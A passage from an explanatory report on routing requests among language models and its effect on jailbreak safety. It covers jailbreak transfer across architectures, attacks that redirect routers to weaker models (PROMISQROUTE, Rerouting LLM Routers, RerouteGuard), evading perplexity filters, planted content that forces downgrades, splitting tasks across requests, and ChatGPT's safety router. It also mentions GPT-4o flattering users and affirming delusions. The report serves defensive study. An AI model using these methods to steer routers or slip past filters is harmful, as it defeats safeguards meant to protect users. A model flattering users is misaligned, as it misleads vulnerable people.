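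This weakens the case for routing between closely related models. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 base and found that the base's activations predicted with about 75% accuracy which jailbreaks would transfer. Two models from the same company may well share a base or much of their training data. However, all 20 models in the study by Angell and colleagues were transformers that write one token at a time, so the study can't show how much a different architecture would reduce similarity.

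Differences in training may matter more than differences in architecture. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried one attack on six models, allowing repeated attempts up to a fixed number of queries. Within that limit, the attack succeeded 2% of the time on Llama 2, 9% on GPT-4o, 44% on Claude Sonnet 4, and 100% on Llama 3, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 and Llama 3 have very similar architectures, so their opposite results are probably due to differences in safety training.

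The evidence on safety classifiers is similar. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) measured how much classifiers disagreed when an attack targeted only one of them. Whether two classifiers belonged to the same family explained 1.1% of the variation in disagreement, and the two that disagreed most were from the same family. The study covered only four classifiers and the *p*-value was 0.070, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from different architectures, but it gives little reason to expect a large one.

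### Diffusion and state-space models

The best evidence so far that an attack on one architecture can fail on another comes from diffusion models. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks designed for ordinary models on four diffusion models. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the AutoDAN attack succeeded between 0.8% and 12.5% of the time. On the diffusion model LLaDA, it succeeded 11.5% of the time, while plain requests with no jailbreak succeeded 17.7% of the time.

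Other attacks still worked on diffusion models. One that rewrites a request to disguise it succeeded 34.2% of the time on LLaDA with HarmBench, and 78% with another set of requests and a different judge. After Gan and colleagues adapted their attack to diffusion models, it succeeded on 61.3% to 76.5% of HarmBench requests, depending on the model. A diffusion model might therefore stop a prompt copied from the internet, but it would offer much less protection from an attacker who knew the system used one.

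Diffusion models also have weaknesses of their own. Li and colleagues found that keeping the most confident predictions first can discard a refusal that was almost as likely. The tokens fixed in the early rounds shape everything that follows, as the opening words do in an ordinary model. Six kinds of jailbreak, including some designed for diffusion models, succeeded an average of 47.9% of the time across four models. A defence that adds randomness to the early choices and rechecks the answer in blocks reduced this to 14.7%. The improvement came from changing how the models generate text, so the architecture alone was not enough to protect them.

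*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) makes an unusually clean comparison between Mamba, a state-space model, and Pythia, a standard transformer of the same size (2.8 billion parameters) trained on the same data. The attacks target the running summary that a state-space model keeps of its input, and the study includes Jamba to test whether a hybrid of the two architectures has the same weakness. But the Mamba and Pythia models were not fine-tuned, so they had no trained refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. The comparison therefore concerns a different kind of robustness, though it illustrates that a new architecture can give attackers a new target.

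### What a pool of models can and can't do

Suppose that an attack beats each of three models 40% of the time, and that a service gives an answer only if all three models comply. If their failures are independent, the attack succeeds

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

of the time. If the same prompts beat all three models, it succeeds 40% of the time, and the extra models add nothing. In between, if 70% of the prompts that beat the first model also beat the second, and 70% of those beat the third, the rate is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 19.6%.

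Requiring agreement means the service has to run three models on each request, and it also increases wrongful refusals. If each model independently refuses 5% of harmless requests, the service will refuse 14.3% of them. A router avoids both problems by using only one model per request, but it doesn't lower the attack's success rate to 6.4%. If it picks one of the three models at random, the attack succeeds 40% of the time, whether or not their failures coincide.

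*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) tested a committee of models on a related problem, judging other models' answers. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions or misleading content placed in the text to sway the verdict. They succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone and 19.3% of the time against a majority vote of seven different models. If all seven had failed independently 73.8% of the time, a majority would have failed about 92% of the time, so some of the other models must have been harder to fool. Attacks also transferred between open models at rates of up to 62.6%, so the models' failures were far from unrelated. Voting is also harder to use with chatbots, because their long answers usually can't be counted the way verdicts can.

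Choosing models at random has another problem, which is that attackers can try again. If each try succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%

Choosing a model at random can even help the attacker. Suppose a prompt always works on one model in a pool of ten and never on the others. An attacker who keeps sending it will probably reach the vulnerable model within 20 tries. If the service used only one of the other nine models, the prompt would never work. Keeping each user on one model would limit this effect, although an attacker could open more accounts.

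The security of a pool therefore depends heavily on its weakest model. If a service randomly assigned each user to one of the six models that Luo and Han tested, and kept them there, the attack would succeed 59% of the time within its query budget, compared with 2% if everyone got Llama 2. Strengthening most of the pool may not help much, because *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* found that attack prompts transfer better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way round.

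### Choosing a model by the kind of prompt

A router could avoid the weakest model if it could predict which model would resist each prompt. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested this with published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. They trained the router on some categories of request and tested it on others. The figures below are the share of requests that received a harmful answer. For the smaller pools of models, they are averages over 200 random pools.

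| Models in the pool | Random choice | Trained router | Best single model | Perfect choice for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.2% | 22.4% | 21.6% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 19.0% | 16.6% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 15.5% | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| 44 | 33.6% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0% |

The zero in the last row means only that, for each request, at least one of the 44 models handled it safely. The trained router did much better than random choice but worse than the best single model. The model with the least harm also refused more harmless requests, at 1.62 times the median rate.

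The comparison is somewhat unfair to the router, since the researchers used the test results to pick the best single model. When they used the training data instead, the model they picked gave harmful answers to 11.3% of requests with the full pool, compared with 8.2% for a tuned router. But the tuned router did better by settling on a different fixed model, and it hardly ever matched models to requests. When the test requests came from familiar categories, it did match them, and it beat even the best single model. Routing by kind of prompt may therefore work against known kinds of attack but fail against new ones, which a defence most needs to handle.

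The router in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to estimate whether a query is security-sensitive, then chooses among 12 open models. Checking for this makes sense because the model that ranked first for security ranked ninth for usefulness. The detector recognised 99.6% of security queries from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones. *SafeRoute* (2025) also adapts to the prompt, but it chooses between a larger and a smaller safety classifier and leaves the answering model unchanged. In its tests, the choice varied with the type of jailbreak.

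No published study appears to test a router that chooses an architecture according to the kind of prompt. Zhang, Huang and colleagues include a mixture-of-experts model in their pool, but they don't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. A router of this kind would also need models with clearly complementary weaknesses, and Bhatti and Vaddina report finding none in their datasets.

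A proper experiment would use a standard transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, a state-space or hybrid model and a diffusion model, all with similar capability and the same training data and safety training. Researchers would train a router to choose among them on some types of jailbreak and test it on others. They would compare it with the best single model, chosen before the test, and with a router over four standard transformers that differ only in their training runs. The second comparison matters most because it would separate the benefit of different architectures from the benefit of having several models.

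The attackers would need to know the whole pool, adapt to each model and get many attempts. The researchers would also need to measure how harmful the answers are, wrongful refusals, quality on harmless tasks and delay. Architectural routing would be worth its extra cost if the mixed pool still let through clearly less harm than the four transformers, without wrongly refusing users more often.

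## Attacks on routers: GPT-5 and the research on misdirected queries

The weakest model in a pool matters even more if attackers can influence which model answers. Most routers choose a model based on the prompt, which the attacker writes. The best-known claim of such an attack is about ChatGPT, but most of the measurements come from routers built to save money.

### The router that came with GPT-5

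OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a system of several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model called gpt-5-main answered most questions in ChatGPT, a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking answered the harder ones, and a router chose between them in real time. Smaller versions of both models took over when users reached their usage limits.

The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and the user's explicit requests, such as asking it to think hard about a problem. OpenAI kept training it on data from real use, including when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. None of these signals measures how dangerous a query is, and the router that moves sensitive conversations to a more careful model came later.

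OpenAI introduced the router partly for convenience. Users had previously picked from a long list of models, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Routing also saves money. But many users disliked losing control over the choice of model, and OpenAI soon said it had fixed faults in the routing.

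In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and its cheap Go plan to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. They got the fast model, by then GPT-5.2 Instant, by default. The router was still in use in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

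OpenAI's tests at launch gave attackers a reason to prefer the fast model. The company inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests, and the table shows the share of answers that automated graders judged unsafe.

| Subject of the request | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% |

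The fast model gave unsafe answers roughly 7 to 50 times as often, though it still resisted more than 93% of the attempts. The jailbreaks came from a fixed list, so an adaptive attacker would probably have done better against both models.

### What Adversa AI showed, and what it inferred

Less than two weeks after GPT-5's launch, Adversa AI, which sells AI security, claimed in *PROMISQROUTE* that a few added words could make the router choose a model with weaker safeguards, so that old jailbreaks worked again.

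In its main test, Adversa tried a long jailbreak on ChatGPT's default setting, and ChatGPT refused. The testers then added a short opening passage meant to make the request look simple, and ChatGPT complied almost immediately. Finally, they selected the reasoning model manually, and it refused after nearly a minute.

In these trials, ChatGPT refused in one case and complied in another. Adversa inferred, mainly from the speed of the answer, that the router had picked a different model. The company gives no success rate and doesn't say how often it repeated the test. In an earlier trial, it had asked for an older model, GPT-4o, by name, but it admits it has no guarantee that GPT-4o answered.

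Adversa began to suspect the router because ChatGPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which seemed too variable for a single deterministic model. But chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so one model can refuse a request and then answer it on the next try.

The added passage may also have affected the model rather than the router. A request for a casual exchange could weaken a refusal, as a fictional setting can. The missing test is to send the original jailbreak, without the passage, directly to the fast model. If the model complied, the router would be the likely cause of Adversa's result. If it refused, the passage probably weakened the refusal. The test would need to be repeated many times.

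Attackers could also jailbreak GPT-5 without manipulating the router. Adversa's favourite jailbreak worked before the company tried to influence the routing. In the same month, the security company NeuralTrust got harmful instructions from GPT-5 by building up a story over several turns, according to OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025). The fast model may have answered in these cases too, but if it did, the router could have chosen it without being manipulated.

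Adversa's account of where the requests went is also doubtful. It names GPT-4 as a possible destination, and SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* adds GPT-3.5. The system card lists only GPT-5 models, so any downgraded requests most likely went to gpt-5-main or one of the smaller versions. Adversa estimates that routing saved OpenAI $1.86 billion a year, but it guessed how the traffic was divided and warns readers not to treat the figure as ground truth. Neither Adversa's article nor SecurityWeek's report includes a reply from OpenAI.

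Adversa did not demonstrate a downgrade, though one is still plausible because the router was designed to take account of users' stated wishes and the fast model was easier to jailbreak. Some later work treats the claim as established. Zhang and colleagues' *RerouteGuard*, for example, cites it as a real case of a hijacked router but does not test it.

Adversa recommends that routers never use the text of a request to choose a model. This would stop the manipulation, but it would also prevent routing by difficulty or danger. Adversa's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, gave SecurityWeek a more practical suggestion, to check requests before they reach the router and make every model safe. If the fast model refuses as reliably as the reasoning model, an attacker gains little by reaching it.

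### Forcing queries to the expensive model

Researchers had shown that routers can be manipulated, with much better evidence, seven months before Adversa's article. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, call the layer that directs queries among models the control plane. It has integrity if adversarial queries can't subvert its decisions. To make this precise, they start from a policy that the operator wants the system to follow, for example a limit ε on the use of the strong model:

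queries sent to the strong model ÷ all queries ≤ ε

An attacker breaks the integrity of the control plane by submitting queries that make the system violate this policy. This integrity differs from a model's resistance to jailbreaks, because an attacker can break it even if every answer is correct and harmless.

In the main experiments, the attacker tried to get queries sent to the strong model. An attacker might do this to run up someone else's bill, or to use an expensive model through an application that charges less than the model costs. The attack uses an automated search to find a short string of tokens that works when placed in front of almost any query.

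Shafran and colleagues first tested four open-source routers from the RouteLLM project. One compares a query with earlier ones, another scores how well each model suits the query, and the other two are trained classifiers, a small one built on the language model BERT and a larger one built on Llama 3. The researchers set each router to send about half the queries to the strong model. When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the attack redirected between 73% and 100% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak model, depending on the router and the type of question.

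An attacker without that knowledge can prepare a string on one router and use it on another. On a set of multiple-choice questions, this sent 16% to 82% of weak-model queries to the strong model. The strings did not harm the answers much. On school mathematics problems, where the strong model was clearly better, redirecting the queries raised accuracy from 44–50% to 63–67%.

The researchers then tried strings made for the open-source routers on three commercial services, using 72 open-ended questions:

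| Commercial router | Result of the attack |
|---|---|
| Unify | 79% to 91% of weak-model queries redirected; cost about 1.7 times as high |
| NotDiamond | 15% to 21% redirected |
| OpenRouter | 9 of 40 strings redirected every query to GPT-4o; cost more than 8 times as high |

NotDiamond already sent 82% of ordinary queries to the strong model, so fewer were left to redirect. On OpenRouter, a string either worked fully or had no effect. The researchers could not explain why, because the service does not document how it routes queries.

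Plain instructions to treat a query as difficult did not work well on the open-source routers. Adversa's added passage was also ordinary English, but this result may not count against its claim, because the GPT-5 router may be easier to influence with ordinary words. OpenAI designed that router to respond to what users explicitly ask for, while the RouteLLM routers learned to predict which model would give the better answer.

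The strings looked like gibberish, so Shafran and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. In one case, the filter caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. When the attacker also searched for strings with normal perplexity, the filter caught none at the same threshold. Over ten such strings per router, the filter's average score for telling altered queries from ordinary ones was 0.66 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The new strings still redirected 51% to 100% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak model.

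These experiments provide little direct evidence about jailbreaks, because a query that reaches the strong model usually also meets the better safeguards. Shafran and colleagues suggested that controlling the routing could help an attacker get harmful content past a system that relies on several models, but they left this for later work.

### Routers that follow the topic

A router can send harmful requests to the wrong model even when nobody attacks it. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three of the RouteLLM routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies. To test whether routers respond to a query's difficulty, they included many questions that a weak model answers as well as a strong one does.

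The open-source routers mostly chose a model based on the query's topic. The router that scores how well each model suits a query sent all simple sums and simple programming tasks to GPT-4o. Adding words related to mathematics or programming to queries on other subjects changed the choice of model 98% of the time.

Routing by topic had a worse effect on harmful requests. The table shows how often each router sent harmful requests and simple programming tasks to the stronger of its two models. Kassem and colleagues took the harmful requests from a set of 50.

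| Router | Harmful requests to the strong model | Simple programming tasks to the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Model-scoring router (open source) | 4% | 100% |
| BERT classifier (open source) | 8% | 100% |
| Llama 3 classifier (open source) | 48% | 92% |
| Bedrock router for Meta models | 69.3% | 32% |
| Bedrock router for Anthropic models | 10% | 30% |

In the tests of the open-source routers, the weak model was Mistral-7B, which complied with every harmful request. GPT-4o refused all of them in plain form but complied with 60% when they used persuasive techniques. A user who typed a plain harmful request into the first system would therefore get a harmful answer about 96% of the time, whereas they would never get one if GPT-4o handled everything. They would not need a jailbreak, or even need to know that there was a router.

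The cause may be the routers' training data. RouteLLM trained them on comparisons in which people, or another model, chose the better of two answers. If a strong model refuses a harmful request and a weak one answers it, some judges will prefer the weak model's answer, and the router will learn to send such requests to the weak model. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the training data. They warn that someone could plant such examples deliberately, though they did not test this.

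Sending harmful requests to a weaker model is dangerous only if that model complies. The Bedrock router for Anthropic models sent 90% of harmful requests to Claude 3 Haiku, the smaller model, but Haiku may have refused them. Kassem and colleagues do not report how often the models behind the Bedrock routers complied, so it is unclear from their results whether this routing caused harm.

### Attacks that aim for weaker safeguards

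Zhang and colleagues later measured downgrade attacks with jailbreaks included. In *RerouteGuard*, they sort attacks on routers by the attacker's aim. Cost escalation forces simple queries to the expensive model, quality hijacking forces difficult ones to the weak model, and safety bypass sends harmful ones to a model that is less likely to refuse. They assume that the first two would be carried out by someone who intercepts other people's queries, and the third by a malicious user.

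They tested all four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The safety tests used 50 harmful requests, each in plain form and in four kinds of jailbreak, for a total of 250 prompts. The table gives results for a gray-box attacker, who can see the router's scores. The first three columns of figures show the share of queries that moved to the model the attacker wanted.

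| Router | Higher cost (mathematics) | Worse answers (mathematics) | Safety bypass | Harmful answers before and after bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| Model-scoring router | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| Similarity router | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
| Llama 3 classifier | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 40.4% → 39.5% |

Attackers could push queries up to the strong model more easily than down to the weak one, probably because extra text tends to make a query look more complex. The low figures for the Llama 3 classifier don't mean it was robust. A box-free attacker, who knows nothing about the router, moved 35.8% of harmful prompts to the weak model and raised the share of harmful answers to 50.8%.

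The share of harmful answers depends mostly on how many prompts reach each model. Alone, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%. If a share *w* of the prompts goes to Mixtral, the expected rate is

76% × *w* + 10.4% × (1 − *w*)

With no attack, *w* is 50% and the formula gives 43.2%, close to the measured 42.8%. After the strongest attack, *w* rises to 96.2% and the formula gives 73.5%, almost exactly the measured rate.

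Introducing the router therefore raised the rate about as much as attacking it did. Sending half of the prompts to Mixtral raised the rate from 10.4% to about 43%, and the attack added another 31 points. If Mixtral had refused as often as GPT-4o, neither step would have raised it. The gap between GPT-5's two models was much smaller in OpenAI's tests, so a successful attack on its router would probably have had less effect.

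Zhang and colleagues also propose a filter that checks queries before they reach the router. It pairs each new query with four ordinary ones, and a small trained model judges whether the two queries in each pair are of the same kind. If most of the pairs don't match, the filter blocks the query. The check takes about 9 milliseconds.

The filter was 99% to 100% accurate on four sets of questions, half of them altered by an attacker. Zhang and colleagues report an average false-positive rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On questions that every router classified as complex, the filter was 96% accurate, so it would wrongly block about 4% of them. Users who ask difficult questions would have them wrongly blocked more often than most users.

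They also tested adaptive attackers. A gray-box attacker who could see both the filter's and the router's scores never succeeded. A white-box attacker, who could also inspect the internals of both, succeeded between 26% and 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the filter. Combining the votes of all four routers didn't help, because the same added text worked on most of them.

These results are less relevant to jailbreaks than they look. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the filter on harmless questions that an attacker wanted to send to the expensive model. They did not report how well it detects harmful prompts altered to reach the weak model. The tests also added text using the same attack methods as the training data, so a new method might get past the filter more often.

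### How a safety router can fail

The success rates measured on these cost-saving routers don't apply to safety routers, but both kinds read text that an attacker can change. A safety router can fail in three main ways.

If the router doesn't flag a request, the strong model answers as if there were no router. This lowers the detection rate *d* in the formula for expected harm. People can disagree about which unflagged requests count as failures, as they did over Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5.

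Timing can also cause this failure. An AI agent may start with a harmless request and later read a web page or email containing an attacker's instructions. A router that chooses only once, at the start, will have already picked a model by then. Bhatti and Vaddina estimated that even a perfect router of this kind would reduce harm by at most two percentage points on AgentDojo, a set of tests for such agents, partly because the best models already did very little harm there.

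After that, the defence depends on checks made while the agent works, or on the model recognising the planted text. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated an attacker who knew which model was answering and chose among prepared versions of the planted text. This lowered GPT-5.4's rate of recognising the attack by 19.6 points, but did not lower the rate for any other model in the pool.

**The request reaches a less protected model.** With downward routing, an attacker may want the classifier to flag a request, because the fallback model might be easier to jailbreak. Whether this helps depends on how useful the fallback model's answer is. If the strong model refuses a share *r*<sub>S</sub> of such requests and the fallback model refuses a share *r*<sub>W</sub>, the attacker gains from a downgrade when

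(1 − *r*<sub>W</sub>)*W* > (1 − *r*<sub>S</sub>)*S*

With the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for Mixtral and GPT-4o, this becomes 0.76*W* > 0.104*S*. The attacker gains from the downgrade if the weak model's answer is worth more than about 14% of the strong model's. The gain is large for instructions that any model knows, because the two answers are worth about the same, but the attacker loses when the request is for expert work that the weak model can't do. Downward routing is therefore a better defence against dangers that depend on rare skill than against harmful content that is easy to produce.

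Bhatti and Vaddina used recorded runs to simulate a system that hands each recognised attack to another model. Hiding the attack from GPT-5.4 raised the estimated harm with some fallback models and lowered it with others, so how often a system raises a flag doesn't show on its own how safe it is.

**Planted content forces a needless downgrade.** If the classifier also reads files, an attacker could target honest users by planting dangerous-looking text in a shared document or code repository. A user who opened it with an AI assistant would get the weaker model, and sticky routing could keep them on it for later requests.

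In *RerouteGuard*, the strongest quality-hijacking attack cut the system's score on mathematics problems from 38.0 to 15.1, but it targeted a router that judges difficulty. Shafran, Kassem, Zhang and their colleagues did not try to force a downgrade by making harmless content look dangerous, so this result is the closest measurement. Forcing a downgrade that way may be easier than hiding a real attack, because a classifier with a wide safety margin is meant to react to weak signs of danger. A more sensitive classifier would miss fewer attacks but make forced downgrades easier.

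### Monitoring across requests

An attacker can also split a harmful task into several requests that each look harmless. A classifier that judges each request separately may then have nothing to flag, whichever model answers.

Monitoring the whole conversation can help. TechTalks' *'Echo chamber' jailbreak attack bypasses GPT-5's new safety system* (2025), which covers NeuralTrust's attack, describes proposals to scan a conversation's full history for emerging patterns and to add up small signs of risk from turn to turn. If ten requests each scored just below the threshold for a flag, their running total could cross a separate threshold before the tenth. This would probably also produce more false positives for people such as security engineers.

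A service can also look for patterns across a user's separate conversations. Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for users whose queries reach the strongest model unusually often, and a safety router could similarly watch for accounts with many requests close to the threshold. The researchers point out that the service would have little data on new users, that some honest users have unusual workloads, and that an attacker could even open a new account for each query.

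An attacker can also split the work among different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company increasingly encountered malicious users who appeared to do this. In one case, a covert influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but could not monitor their use in another company's service.

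## ChatGPT's safety router: moving sensitive conversations to a more careful model

On 2 September 2025, less than a month after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI announced a second use for ChatGPT's router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where the system detects signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected.

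ChatGPT's safety router is the main deployed case of upward routing, and OpenAI built it to protect people in crisis rather than to stop attackers. Bellan (2025) reports in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that some ChatGPT models had agreed with users' delusions instead of redirecting the conversation. OpenAI was also facing a wrongful death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

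OpenAI began testing the safety router on the last weekend of September. Users noticed the switches, and on 28 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained them in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such conversations. The router decided separately for each message, so a switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

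Anthropic's sticky routing, by contrast, keeps a conversation on the fallback model for about an hour. With per-message routing, a false alarm affects only one answer. But a router that relies too heavily on the latest message may return someone to the default model while they are still in danger.

### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI credits the reasoning models' safety to a training method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and how to reason about them. Older methods mostly showed models examples of good and bad answers and left them to infer the rules.

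In deliberative alignment, developers give a model the relevant rules in its prompt, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model grades these examples against the rules. Developers then train the first model on the best examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so it has to learn to recall the rules. Further training rewards answers that comply with them.

When a user later sends an ambiguous message, the reasoning model can work out which rules apply and what the earlier conversation implies before it answers. A fast model starts its answer almost at once, and the opening words shape the rest. According to OpenAI, reasoning models trained this way follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts.

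The second method, safe completions, rewards the model during training for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. Older safety training taught models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request was allowed. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI argues that the older approach works badly when the user's intention is unclear, because a request may be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail.

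If someone who has written about feeling hopeless asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, a flat refusal ends the conversation. A safe completion could leave out the amount, respond to the feelings they described, give a crisis line number and explain what to do if someone has already taken too much.

In the formula for expected harm, each flagged request is either refused or answered. A safe completion counts as an answer, so it may not raise the refusal rate *r*, but it lowers *W*, the harm from the receiving model's answer.

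OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking was safer and more helpful than its predecessor o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, and that its mistakes were less severe. The company found the same pattern in controlled experiments. The fast model handled requests for illegal help better than GPT-4o did, which OpenAI attributes to safe completions, but it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers rated the sexual exploitation failures as low severity.

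All GPT-5 models had this training, so it can't explain why a reasoning model would handle distress better than GPT-5's fast model. It could help explain why someone using the older GPT-4o would get a safer answer after being routed to either model.

### Replacing the slow model with a fast one

OpenAI changed the routing on 3 October, within a week of starting the test. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it had trained GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, to recognise and respond to distress, and the model now did "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on these questions. For users who had selected automatic routing or a model that doesn't reason, ChatGPT would send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant so that help came sooner. The notes give no figures for the comparison or the time saved.

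This was still upward routing for someone who had chosen GPT-4o, but the protection now came from better training for such conversations rather than from extra reasoning.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published later that month, evaluates the new model. OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of good and bad responses and tested the model on more than 1,000 conversations in each of three areas. It picked conversations likely to draw a bad response, so the scores don't represent ordinary use. An automated grader measured how often responses complied with the descriptions. Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones.

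| Measure | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant responses, August version of GPT-5 → October version (automated grader) | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated reduction in non-compliant responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

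The clinicians' ratings are the most useful evidence here. OpenAI used the same descriptions to train the model and to grade it automatically, so a high automated score may partly reflect training on the grading criteria. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the August version. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, compared with about half the time for random guessing. OpenAI gives only relative reductions for these ratings, so we can't tell from them how many bad responses remained.

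None of these tests compares routed conversations with unrouted ones. The comparison with GPT-4o comes closest, since a user who had chosen GPT-4o could be switched to the new GPT-5 model. But it matches the router's effect only if the router catches every sensitive conversation. If the router caught 80% of them, a 52% reduction in undesired responses would shrink to about 42%. OpenAI's post doesn't report the router's detection rate.

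The tests also leave out GPT-5-thinking, so they don't support the claim that the fast model had caught up with it. Still, the fast model's improvement makes the October change easier to justify, because a reasoning model can take so long that the person leaves before it answers. In Adversa AI's trial, GPT-5-thinking took nearly a minute to refuse a request.

Suppose the reasoning model responds well 95% of the time (an invented figure) and nobody gives up waiting for the fast model. The August version of the fast model scored 77% on self-harm and suicide, so the reasoning model would help more people unless at least 19% gave up waiting for it. The October version scored 91%, which lowers that threshold to about 4%. For psychosis and mania, the threshold falls from about 72% to 3%.

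The calculation treats all bad answers as equally harmful. If the reasoning model's remaining mistakes were much less serious, a longer wait could still be worthwhile. A service could also show a crisis line immediately while the reasoning model works, which would reduce the conflict between speed and care.

### Users who wanted the model they had chosen

Many paying subscribers were furious that ChatGPT was moving them away from their preferred model, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, one subscriber described choosing GPT-4o but being moved to a more limited version of GPT-5, where the chat stayed whatever they wrote about. This doesn't fit Turley's account of temporary switches. The subscriber suspected a fault and asked whether OpenAI planned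 to offer an opt-out. OpenAI's support staff had explained that a safety test was moving some messages to GPT-5 when the system detected emotional or sensitive content.

Users also objected to the lack of notice. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT told them about a switch only if they asked. This hid switches mostly from ordinary users, since an attacker could identify the answering model from technical data recorded with the conversation, as Lex (2025) did in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*.

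Lex, a ChatGPT user, examined 48 exchanges and found that harmless messages had triggered the router. A plain instruction to shorten the last reply stayed with the chosen model. When Lex praised the reply, called the chatbot by a pet name and then gave much the same instruction, the router sent the message to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". A question about the chatbot's persona also triggered a switch.

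This is good evidence that the router sometimes reacted to messages without any sign of distress, but 48 exchanges from one user can't show how often. Lex also argues that OpenAI had promised to act only on acute distress, but the announcement gave acute distress as one example of a sensitive conversation. It left unclear what else counted as sensitive, and Turley's statement did little to clarify this.

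False alarms may well be frequent, because the conversations the router is meant to catch are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so they total at most 0.09% of messages. If a router caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of all other messages (both invented rates), it would switch about 5,800 messages in every million, and only about 810 of those, or 14%, would belong to any of the three groups. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting enough of these conversations means tolerating some false positives.

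Turley replied to the complaints without offering an opt-out. He compared the switches to ChatGPT's existing practice of sending difficult questions to reasoning models, and said the aim was to give answers that follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

There is a reasonable case for overriding the user's choice in a crisis. Some people had become strongly attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering and led it to affirm destructive emotions. An opt-out might appeal most to the people the router was meant to protect. But this argument supports a router that switches models only in a crisis, and it is much weaker for friendly messages like Lex's. It also doesn't justify switching without notice, since a short label could tell users about the switch and they would still be protected.

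### What OpenAI withdrew, and what it kept

In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching "for reasoning" for free and Go users, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The entry doesn't mention safety switching. Several outlets described the change more broadly, as the withdrawal of the model router.

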